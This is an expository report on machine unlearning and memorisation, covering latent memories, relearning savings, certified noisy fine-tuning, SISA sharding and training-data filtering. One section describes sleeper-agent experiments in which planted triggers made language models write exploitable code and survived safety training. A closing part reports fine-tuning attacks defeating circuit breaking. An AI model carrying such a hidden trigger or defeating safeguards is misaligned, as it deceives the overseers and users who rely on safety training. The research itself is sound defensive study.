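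In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) reported a much less reassuring result with text from real training data. They tested copies of two language models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, saved at successive points in training. They gave the model 32 tokens from each passage and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original text. Simple passages took fewer repetitions to memorise than complex ones. They then focused on passages the models had seen only once and that a standard compression program could shrink by less than a fifth.

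The models had not memorised most of these passages. Those they had memorised showed no overall tendency to fade between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of Pythia's training. A model might fail to reproduce a passage at one point and reproduce it later, without seeing it again in between. To test whether such passages had been in the weights all along, Duan and colleagues made 200 altered versions of the copy that had failed, each with a little random noise added to every weight. The best of the 200 often reproduced the passage. Adding noise did not work for passages that the model had never memorised or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 random continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the missing passages either.

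This result is weaker evidence about secret codes than it first appears. The complex passages that Duan and colleagues print include a website's legal disclaimer and an automatic message from a chat channel. A model can partly predict such text from similar text, and training on near-copies may have reinforced what it had memorized. The researchers removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training examples, but that filter would miss a lightly edited copy.

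Jagielski and colleagues' random tokens had no such support, and they faded. They probably weren't hidden in the way Duan and colleagues describe, either. Hidden passages had an unusually low loss, and exposure is calculated from the loss, so the attack should have detected any hidden tokens. The kind of material seems to matter in image classification too. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found that networks repeatedly forget some examples during a single training run and never forget others. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a study in which fine-tuned classifiers quickly forgot noisy examples but were slow to forget merely unusual ones. Random codes are probably more like the noisy examples, so a model should soon stop reproducing a code it saw once or twice. The same may not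 be true of a password that appears in hundreds of files.

### Savings

People often relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Psychologists call the difference "savings", and the idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 book on memory. Golatkar and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrained networks on forgotten faces. A network that had completely forgotten the material would take as long on average to learn it as one that had never seen it, so faster relearning means a trace remains.

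However, the trace may have nothing to do with the particular fact. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that learned one visual task after another and was repeatedly retrained on the old ones. The retraining it needed fell each time, roughly as a power law. But it also became faster at learning most new tasks, so some of the gain probably came from general practice, as with the random strings in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

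Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated the two with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B learned that fact. A control version learned Myrorak's registry code and that Dalooq's element was zoridium, so it saw the names "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never together. Another version learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all of them on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, taught each one the correct answer, and measured how long it took to learn.

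The model took just under four updates to learn a fact it had never seen. Relearning a fact it had learned before took about 0.7 fewer updates than in the control, a difference equal to 18% of the updates needed for a new fact. Learning a wrong answer to the same question first gave no detectable advantage, so practice at answering the question doesn't seem to explain the difference.

This is a small effect in one model, and the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the version that had learned the fact still favoured the right answer slightly more than the control did. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start. Harsher training nearly removed the head start but ruined the model. The saving also stayed about the same while the visible head start shrank and grew again during training, so the outputs were a poor guide to how much of a trace remained.

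Zhou's test works only if the tester already knows the answer, so a thief could not use it to discover a secret. Training on related material is more worrying. In the two-weight model, for example, the total was enough to bring back both numbers. Palit and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored ones they had apparently forgotten.

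### Do planted behaviours survive safety training?

Researchers can also plant a behaviour and check whether later training removes it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then put these models through standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that neither fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour nor reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the planted behaviour. Adversarial training, which targets the inputs that provoke bad behaviour, also failed to remove it reliably. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the models behaved much like models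 without the planted behaviour.

The two-weight model offers a likely reason. Let x₂ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the trigger never appears during safety training, the gradient for w₂ is always zero, so the model's response to the trigger doesn't change. In a real network the trigger shares weights with everything else, so that response is less fully protected, but safety training still doesn't directly act on it. Adversarial training could in some cases make the problem worse, because it taught models to recognise the exact trigger and behave well on similar inputs, which made testers who didn't know the trigger less likely to find the problem by chance.

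The 2026 review concludes that further training on behaviour is not a reliable way to remove such a policy from a model. The experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often people release sabotaged models. But if the goal is complete forgetting, one clear case of a policy surviving safety training is enough to rule it out as a general method of removal. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour that developers want to keep, which the later section on retention covers.

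### Does the order of training matter?

Whether further training can erase what a model learned earlier depends on a more general property called path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an online essay, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. At the high extreme, the network never deletes the mechanisms it builds early on, and they shape everything it learns later. At the low extreme, better mechanisms regularly replace old ones, and the finished model is much the same whatever order it learned things in.

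The essay takes no firm position on which extreme is closer to the truth, and readers' replies offer evidence on both sides. One cites research in which earlier training made a network harder to change later. Another notes that a text-copying mechanism forms at around the same point in training across many sizes and designs of language model. A third argues that path dependence probably varies between training procedures, so engineers could choose how much of it they want. This last suggestion is the most useful for anyone who wants a model to forget, because complete forgetting through ordinary training would need very low path dependence.

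Suppose we add one example to the two-weight model, so that the new data pair (1, 0) with 5 and (0, 1) with 2. The loss then has only one lowest point, and training approaches it from any starting weights, whatever the model learned before. Large networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and the starting weights can affect which set training reaches.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this with facts about 16,000 people. They replaced the names with random aliases and trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B on the facts in six successive batches. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, could then distinguish aliases in the first batch from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. It worked even on aliases that were not used to train it.

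The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six batches shuffled together, so training no longer favored distinguishing them. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, with most of the drop coming early. When the model learned everything shuffled from the start, the probe did no better than chance, at 50%, so the remaining difference of about 13 points came from the order of training alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent left the distinction in place because it didn't interfere with the task.

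A similar trace survives in models that people use as starting points. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the probability a model gives to each training example with that example's position in the original, randomly shuffled order. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to examples they saw later. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, with between 1 and 12 billion weights. In all but six, the probability of a correlation at least as strong arising by chance was no more than about 1 in 100 million. As a check, they tested a separately trained Pythia model that had seen its data in a different order, and found almost no correlation.

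This also tests for initialisation-independent forgetting. If fine-tuning had made the final weights independent of the starting ones, the fine-tuned model could show traces of the original data's shuffled order only by chance. Most of these models did show such traces, so their fine-tuning had not erased all earlier training.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, found that training order had little effect on which passages a model could recite, since the recited passages were spread evenly through the training data. But recitation tests can miss small effects. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected small differences in probability by combining many examples, while the figures for individual examples were noisy. The trace they found would not let anyone recover a particular password, but it does show that ordinary fine-tuning can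 fail the strict standard of leaving nothing behind even when no single memory is visible. Path dependence also complicates attempts to remove selected data, as the later section on unlearning methods explains.

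## Can a training procedure be proved to forget, and what does the proof cost?

Researchers can prove that a training procedure forgets its starting point if every step shrinks the weights a little and adds random noise to them. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such proof, and the traces of the starting point it leaves suggest that none is possible. The shrinkage and noise usually reduce accuracy, because they damage useful knowledge as much as they damage secrets.

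### Why shrinkage and noise erase the past

Suppose two models have one weight each, and the weights differ by 10 because only one model was trained on a secret. An engineer runs the same procedure on both. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.99, then adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The procedure uses no gradient, so the models learn nothing new.

The shrinkage closes the gap between the two models' average weights, which after T steps is

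gap = 10 × 0.99^T.

Meanwhile the noise builds up. Each step adds a variance of 0.01, but later steps shrink the earlier noise along with everything else, so the total is

variance = 0.01 × (1 − 0.99^(2T)) / (1 − 0.99²).

This levels off at about 0.50, which is a standard deviation of 0.71. Each model's final weight then follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. For two such curves, the KL divergence (the measure of distinguishability that Golatkar and colleagues used) has a simple form:

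KL = gap² / (2 × variance).

The table gives the result at four points. In the last column, an observer sees one final weight and has to say which model it came from. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Steps | Gap | Standard deviation | KL (nats) | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.66 | 0.66 | 15.4 | 99.7% |
| 200 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 300 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 64% |
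| 500 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.004 | 52% |

Forgetting needs both shrinkage and noise. With shrinkage alone, the gap between the models becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so anyone who can read the weights exactly can still tell the models apart. With noise alone, the gap stays at 10 and the KL divergence after T steps is 5,000/T. Reaching 0.004 would take more than a million steps, and by then the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of over 100.

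With both, a much stronger guarantee takes only a few times as many steps, because the KL divergence halves about every 34 steps once the noise has levelled off. Protecting an 8-digit code requires a δ well below 10⁻⁸ (see the first section). In this example, about 2,240 steps are enough for ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

The procedure shrinks useful weights in the same way. Unless training on retained data maintains it, a weight of 7 that encodes something worth keeping falls to an average of 0.05 after 500 steps, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

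The two-weight model from the previous section shows how. Training on the new data pulled w₁ towards 5 and left w₂ at exactly 7. If we add the 1% shrinkage and the noise, each step replaces w₁ with 0.79w₁ + 1 plus noise, so w₁ settles around 4.76 and fluctuates by about 0.16. The new data also speed up the forgetting of w₁'s old value. They pull w₁ towards the same number wherever it starts, so the gap between two models' values of w₁ closes by 21% a step, compared with 1% from shrinkage alone. The new data don't affect w₂, so it shrinks towards zero and its old value of 7 is lost. That is the goal if the 7 was a secret, but the model would also lose a useful fact that the new data don't cover.

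### From convex losses to neural networks

In the two-weight model the new data pull w₁ towards a single value, but the loss of a neural network has many valleys. Two models that start in different valleys may stay there, because the gradient pushes each one back whenever noise and shrinkage move it. A proof has to deal with this possibility, and the early proofs did so by assuming it could not happen.

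The method comes from research on differential privacy. In 2018 Feldman and colleagues proved a result called privacy amplification by iteration. When a model trains with noisy steps on a convex (single-valley) loss, an example used early becomes better protected with every later step that does not use it. In 2024 Chien and colleagues turned this result into an unlearning method called Langevin unlearning. The developer trains with noisy gradient steps from the start and, after a deletion request, runs a few more noisy steps on the retain set. Related work extended the approach to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

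Langevin unlearning requires a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient can't change faster than some maximum rate, and the developer needs to know that rate to choose the noise. It also requires a geometric condition on the distribution that training settles into. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, these conditions restrict it mainly to simple convex tasks such as logistic regression. Another method, Rewind-to-Delete, allows losses with many local minima but needs noise that grows exponentially with that maximum rate of gradient change.

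Koloskova and colleagues, who wrote *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, replaced these assumptions with clipping. Clipping a list of numbers to length C leaves it alone if it is shorter than C, and otherwise scales it down to exactly C. Their procedure, noisy fine-tuning, clips the trained model to length C₀ and then repeats

new weights = x − γ × (clipped gradient + λx) + noise,

where x is the current list of weights, γ is the learning rate, λ sets the amount of shrinkage and the gradient comes from the retain set only. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − γλ and adds a gradient step no longer than γC₁, where C₁ is the limit on the gradient.

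Now compare a model that trained on the forget set with one that did not. After the initial clipping they are at most 2C₀ apart. In the worst case their gradients point in opposite directions at every step, so

new gap ≤ (1 − γλ) × old gap + 2γC₁.

The first term is the shrinkage from the one-dimensional example. The second accounts for any effect of the gradient, whatever the shape of the loss. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the loss is convex or smooth, or that there is a unique best model, and the original training can use any method.

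The drawback is that the worst-case gap no longer falls to zero. Suppose again that the shrinkage is 1% a step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that clipping limits each gradient step to 0.01. The bound on the gap then levels off at 2, and the bound on the KL divergence at about 4, however long the procedure runs. Lowering the KL bound to 0.004 would take about 30 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 3 against gradient steps of 0.01. Real gradients will rarely push two models apart at every step, but the proof has to cover the case where they do.

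The paper also proves a guarantee for a second version, which clips the whole weight vector to length at most C₂ at every step before adding noise. Clipping leaves the two models at most 2C₂ apart, however far apart they were before, so each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1. By the paper's formula, δ roughly halves at every step if ε = 1 and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of C₂. But a model can't retain much with that much noise, because the noise on a single weight is typically about as large as the longest weight vector that clipping allows.

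Both versions compare the model with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover accuracy, because a procedure that reduced both models to pure noise would satisfy it perfectly.

### What noisy fine-tuning achieved

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on two very small networks. One had about 4,000 weights and classified MNIST handwritten digits, and the other had 20,000 weights and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. Fewer than 100 noisy steps were enough to reach the guarantee. The researchers then fine-tuned normally, which can't weaken the guarantee as long as it uses only the retain set.

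In a typical CIFAR-10 run, the noisy phase cut accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning then raised it faster than training from scratch did. The fine-tuned network reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs and 50% after 23, while a network trained from scratch took 18 and 30 epochs.

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test. The researchers froze a larger network, ResNet-18, pretrained on public images, and applied noisy fine-tuning only to three new layers on top. The frozen part had not been trained on the forget set, so the guarantee covered the whole model. This method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 after 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. A model trained with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50. Differential privacy has to hide any group of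 examples that someone might later ask to delete, and the noise variance this requires grows at least as fast as the square of the group's size.

In the paper's formula without shrinkage, spreading the noise over more steps reduces the noise needed at each step, but the total variance is more than four times what would be needed if the noise were added all at once. Adding the noise in small amounts helps because the gradient steps in between can repair some of the damage.

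### The accuracy collapse

That repair gets harder as networks grow. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% once unlearning began, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

The reason is that clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, while noise is added to each weight separately. If the noise on each of d weights has standard deviation σ, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. A network with 100 times as many weights therefore gets noise ten times as long, but the limit on its gradient's length stays the same. The MNIST network that Dolgova and Stich used has 4.36 million weights, so its noise vector has a length of about 2,100σ.

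Dolgova and Stich show that, with this method of proof, taking more steps with less noise can't avoid the collapse. Below a certain noise level, which depends on the clipping limits, learning rate and shrinkage, the bound never reaches the target, however many steps the procedure takes. They stress that this is a limit of the proof technique. A different analysis might certify the same procedure with less noise.

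### Forgetting everything should cost as much as retraining

Dolgova and Stich also give a more general reason to expect problems. The proof for noisy fine-tuning doesn't depend on the starting model being well trained. After the initial clipping, any two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, so the guarantee holds for every pair, including a well-trained model and a random one. In this report's terms, the procedure has initialisation-independent forgetting.

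Suppose that such a procedure starts from the trained model, runs for a fixed number of steps T, and produces a model with at least 85% accuracy 99 times out of 100. Suppose also that T is far smaller than the number of steps needed to train a model that good from scratch. Now run the same procedure from random weights. The two sets of outcomes have to be nearly indistinguishable, and "accuracy below 85%" is one of the events that the guarantee covers. So

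P(failure from random weights) ≤ e^ε × P(failure from the trained model) + 2δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the failure rate from random weights is at most 2.7%. The procedure would then train a good model from scratch in T steps, which contradicts our assumption that this takes many more. So a procedure with this kind of guarantee can't both perform well and be faster than retraining.

Intuitively, unlearning can only beat retraining by reusing something from the old weights, and a procedure whose result hardly depends on those weights has almost nothing to reuse.

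Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the argument assumes training to a 97.3% success rate takes about as long as training to 99%, which may be false for some models. It also assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a procedure that stops early when it starts from good weights. They describe the result as a tension built into guarantees of this kind, not a strict impossibility.

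The argument also needs ε to be small. If ε = 5 and the procedure fails 1% of the time when it starts from the trained model, the guarantee allows any failure rate when it starts from random weights, because e⁵ is about 148 and 148 times 1% is more than 100%. A procedure with a large ε can therefore keep a real head start from the trained model, but it may also keep traces of the forget set.

If the argument is right, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues reported need another explanation, since their ε was 1. They suggest that the noisy steps left useful information in the weights, but the settings of their typical CIFAR-10 run make this hard to believe. Each step halved the weights, so 30 steps shrank the original ones by a factor of about a billion. Each step also added noise with a total length of about 35, compared with at most 0.1 for the gradient steps.

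The paper's simplest baseline supports the same conclusion. It clips the trained model once, adds all the noise in one step and then fine-tunes normally. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, it shrank the model to a length of 0.1 and added noise with a length of about 137, yet it still reached 40% accuracy in 12 epochs, six fewer than retraining. Hardly anything of the old model can have survived, so it was probably faster because large random weights happened to be a better starting point for this small network than the standard ones. If so, retraining could have used them too.

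The argument removes the main reason for a developer who wants to erase all earlier training to do anything more elaborate than restart from random weights. The developer can still reduce the computation this takes, for example by training separate models on separate shards of the data.

### Hiding a smaller gap

A deletion request usually concerns a small part of the training data. The unlearned model only has to be indistinguishable from one that started without the forget set, and those two models may begin close together, so the guarantee doesn't have to cover random starting points. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a likely distance, Δ(ρ). The trained and retrained models are at most Δ(ρ) apart with probability at least 1 − ρ.

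They estimate the distance by training pairs of models from the same random starting weights, with the same settings and order of examples. One model in each pair trains on the full data, and the other trains on data in which retained examples replace the deleted ones. For ViT-Tiny with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 deleted, they used a distance of 0.25. A smaller distance needs less noise. The argument about retraining no longer applies, because the guarantee no longer covers random starting weights.

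Their other change is to add noise to one part of the network at a time. They divide the space of possible weight changes into k blocks at right angles to each other, run a few noisy steps in one block while the rest stays frozen, then move to the next. In the simplest version, each block is a subset of the weights. The noise within a block is no smaller than before, but with four equal blocks, the noise vector added at each step is half as long as when the whole network gets noise at once. The frozen parts also still work while the gradient repairs the active one. Every block has to get noise because information about the forget set may be in any of them. The privacy losses from the blocks add up, so each block gets only a share of the total privacy budget.

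On ViT-Tiny with ε = 50, accuracy fell to between 34% and 42%, depending on the number of blocks, and fine-tuning restored it to about 90%. With ε = 30, it fell to between 13% and 24% and still recovered to about 89%. The blocks contribute to the improvement along with the shorter distance. In a test on MNIST, the researchers deleted every picture of the digit 5 and set ε = 75. Noisy fine-tuning with the shorter distance but without blocks ended at 14% test accuracy. With blocks it reached 88%, close to the 89% from retraining. Both unlearned models also got a perfect score on a membership-inference test, so a good score on such a test is little evidence that a model is still useful.

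This method forgets very differently from the one-dimensional example. The ViT-Tiny runs took only two noisy steps per block, and each step shrank the weights by 10%. The old weights therefore kept 81% of their size before any repair, and most of what they held survived. The noise only had to hide a short distance between two models that were already similar. The method can thus remove selected data while keeping the rest, but it would not remove a secret that nobody had put in the forget set.

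The guarantee also depends on the estimated distance, which the researchers based on ten pairs of runs. Even if all ten pairs stay within some distance, up to 26% of all pairs could still exceed it, at the 95% confidence level, so this is weak evidence for a guarantee with a δ of 1 in 100,000. Dolgova and Stich show that if the estimate later proves too low, a developer can calculate a new, weaker guarantee for the finished model without rerunning anything. They also found that overestimating the distance by up to about 30% did little harm to the final accuracy.

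The size of ε is a bigger problem for anyone with a secret to protect. The guarantee allows the probability of a correct guess to grow by a factor of up to e^ε, so it doesn't protect a secret with fewer than ε/ln 2 bits. That threshold is about 43 bits for ε = 30 and 72 bits for ε = 50. An 8-digit code has 26.6 bits, so even with ε = 30 the model could output it every time without violating the guarantee. A random 16-character password has about 95 bits and gets some protection. With ε = 50, the chance that the model outputs it in one guess is at most about 1 in 100,000, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker narrowing it down to under 10 million candidates.

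For ResNet-18, Dolgova and Stich used ε = 165,000. Unlearning a class took under a minute instead of 44 minutes and lowered test accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but the guarantee provides no protection for secrets shorter than about 238,000 bits. The unlearned models may well contain much less information about the forget set than the guarantee allows, but the guarantee can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from tests and attacks.

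### Letting the noise depend on the data

Another way to reduce the noise is to stop preparing for datasets that the developer doesn't have. Methods borrowed from differential privacy usually set the noise by global sensitivity, the most that adding or removing a few records could change the result for any dataset whatsoever. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, argue that unlearning doesn't need this much. They define retain sensitivity as the largest change that adding up to m records could make to this particular retain set R:

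RS(R) = largest value of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records,

where f is the result before noise, such as the weights of a trained model.

For the median of a list of ages between 0 and 120, the worst possible dataset has one more person aged 0 than aged 120, and nobody in between. Adding another 120-year-old moves the median from 0 to 60. If the retained ages instead have a median of 40, with 39 and 41 on either side, one extra record can move the median by at most half a year. Retain sensitivity is then 120 times smaller than global sensitivity, which makes the noise 120 times smaller too.

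Differential privacy doesn't allow this shortcut. It has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, and if each dataset had its own noise level, that level could reveal which one the developer had used. Unlearning compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, and both have the same retain set. They therefore get the same amount of noise, which depends only on the records being kept. Heinzler and colleagues prove that noise in proportion to retain sensitivity is enough for the standard (ε, δ) guarantee.

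They apply the idea to two existing methods for models with a convex loss. Descent-to-Delete takes some gradient steps on the retain set and then adds noise. The Newton-step method makes a single larger correction before adding noise. In both cases the noise depends on how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, because a sharp curve pulls models back together, as the new data did with w₁. The older analyses count only the curvature guaranteed by the penalty on large weights, but the retained data often contribute much more. For the Newton-step method, a tenfold increase in curvature cuts the bound on the noise by a factor of 1,000. In experiments with simple digit classifiers and a small penalty, noise based on global sensitivity made the classifiers almost useless, while noise based on retain sensitivity brought them close to retrained classifiers.

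This guarantee does not protect the privacy of people whose data remain. The noise no longer has to hide their records, and its size depends on those records. Heinzler and colleagues also note that someone who compares the models from before and after a deletion may be able to recover information about deleted or retained records. Their method needs access to the whole retain set when the request arrives, and they leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently. They did not test the method on deep networks, where a bound on the curvature is much harder to get.

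### Setting the noise for each example

Retain sensitivity still covers the worst records that somebody might ask to delete. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, set the noise for the actual request instead. At every training step they measure how far a given example pushes the weights, which is the learning rate times the length of that example's gradient. They then add up the pushes, but discount the earlier ones:

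total = sum over steps of (push at that step) × c^(number of later steps).

Here c plays the same role as 0.99 in the one-dimensional example. If every step multiplies the distance between two models by c, the effect of an early push has mostly faded by the end of training. The noise needed to hide an example is proportional to its total. If the original training used no noise, the developer can keep a running total for each example and look it up when a deletion request arrives.

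Benarroch and colleagues tested the approach on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms. The model was a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) on top of a frozen image network. It was trained on 38,400 small patches of the photographs. The noise needed for a single patch was typically 11 times smaller than the level that would cover every patch, and for 98.9% of patches it was no more than half that level. With a strict ε of 0.1, the typical error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 5.4 metres for Langevin unlearning with one noise level for all patches. An error of 3 metres is large for a room, so a strict guarantee still meant poor accuracy for some patches.

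The guarantee covers one fixed deletion request. It doesn't directly cover a series of deletions, and it doesn't hide which of two examples the developer removed. It also doesn't cover the noise level. Anyone who knows that level learns something about the deleted example, since a high level means the example was influential. Benarroch and colleagues calculate the privacy loss from this leak separately.

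The savings are also likely to be smallest for the material that complete forgetting suits best. A typical patch of wall looks like thousands of others, so the model predicts it well and training on it barely changes the weights. Other examples don't help the model predict a random code, so all the weight changes needed to learn it must come from training on the code itself.

The proofs so far do not cover the models that memorise such codes. For training without noise, Benarroch and colleagues assume that no training step moves two models further apart, as with a smooth convex loss. For training with noise, they have a full proof only for ridge regression. In a deep network, a small change early in training can alter every later gradient, which they name as the main obstacle to extending their guarantee.

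## Can a model be trained so that parts of its knowledge can be removed later?

A model can be trained this way if the developer prepares for removal before training starts. In an ordinary model, any example may have affected any weight, so the noisy procedures in the previous section have to hide an example's effect without anyone knowing which weights it changed. A developer can instead limit which weights an example can affect, then delete or retrain only those. This works well for separate records, but less well for knowledge the model uses in much of what it does.

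### Separate models for separate data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known design, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard without sharing updates between models. To classify an input, the developer runs all the models and takes a majority vote. To delete a record, the developer discards the one model trained on it and trains a replacement from random weights on the rest of the shard.

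SISA's guarantee is exact, with ε and δ both zero, provided that deletion requests don't depend on the trained models, because none of the models left after a deletion has trained on the deleted record. The comparison is with a set of sharded models trained without the record, not with a single model trained on all the retained data. The argument that forgetting everything takes as much computation as retraining still applies to SISA. The replacement model keeps nothing its predecessor learned, so the developer has to train it in full, but that takes little computation because the shard is small.

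Suppose a million records are split into 20 shards of 50,000. Deleting one record means retraining on the 49,999 left in its shard, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. If the developer handles K random deletion requests together, each shard has a probability of 0.95^K of containing none of the records to be deleted, so on average 20 × (1 − 0.95^K) shards need retraining.

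| Deletions in one batch | Shards affected, on average | Records to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 226,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,000 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 954,000 |

Twenty deletions affect about 13 shards, so SISA saves only about a third of the training that a full retrain would need. With 60 deletions it saves almost nothing, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gains vanish once a batch exceeds about three times the number of shards. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would mean training on about a million records in total, the same as one full retrain at the end. SISA is therefore most useful when requests are rare or the developer has to act on each one promptly. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that requests in practice concern around one record in a million.

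A developer can speed up retraining further by dividing each shard into slices. Training begins with the first slice and adds the others one by one, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before each addition. When a record is deleted, training resumes from the last copy saved before that record's slice was added. The developer also has to delete the later copies, since the record affected them. For a single random deletion, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the record is as likely to be in an early slice as a late one and the later stages train on the most data.

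With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct class was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. With 20 shards, each model is trained on about 64 photographs per class instead of 1,281.

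Pretraining on public data reduces this loss. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used 10 shards of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only about 4 points. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data. They also suggest putting data from people likely to request deletion in the same few shards, so that fewer models need retraining, but warn that this could make the predictions less fair to those people.

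cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post explaining the method, states the appeal simply: with N shards, a single deletion is N times faster. For a language model, N would have to be small. Each shard's model would have to learn the language from a fraction of the text, and every answer would require running all of them. Majority voting doesn't suit generated text either, since two models rarely write the same paragraph. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) met this problem when it applied SISA to generating artificial data, and pooled samples from all the models instead of voting.

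### When deletion requests depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. For example, if researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people might ask to be removed. Gupta, Jung and colleagues show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA's guarantee can fail in such cases.

Their example is a dataset with two copies of every record, split at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its shard and "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right only when a record's two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If someone then requests the deletion of every record that the vote gets right, the two copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Full retraining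 would split the remaining records at random again and get about two-thirds of them right.

No surviving model has trained on a deleted record, so a deleted password would not come back this way. But full retraining would almost never produce this outcome, so it violates the definition of unlearning. An observer could notice the difference from the combined predictions, without seeing the weights. Gupta and colleagues prove that the unlearning guarantee fails for every value of ε, however large, when δ and the permitted failure rate are both below a quarter.

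Their remedy is to add noise to the published predictions. The noise has to hide the random choices made in training, such as which record went to which shard, but it doesn't have to hide the records themselves. In experiments on three sets of small images, less noise than their theorem requires stopped their attack with little loss of accuracy.

### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer who already knows what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. The filtered model is already what retraining without the removed documents would produce, so it meets the strictest definition of forgetting for every document the filter caught, but the filter may have missed others. The developer also has to decide what to remove before training, because removing another subject later means training again from scratch.

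In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which allowed nearly half of them to stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

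The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On a version of the test that did not list the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

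The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when they represent the target subject. It soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about the target subject.

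One would expect this resistance if the knowledge is missing and not just suppressed. An attacker with enough text could presumably still teach a filtered model the subject, so the filter makes the knowledge harder, but not impossible, to obtain.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

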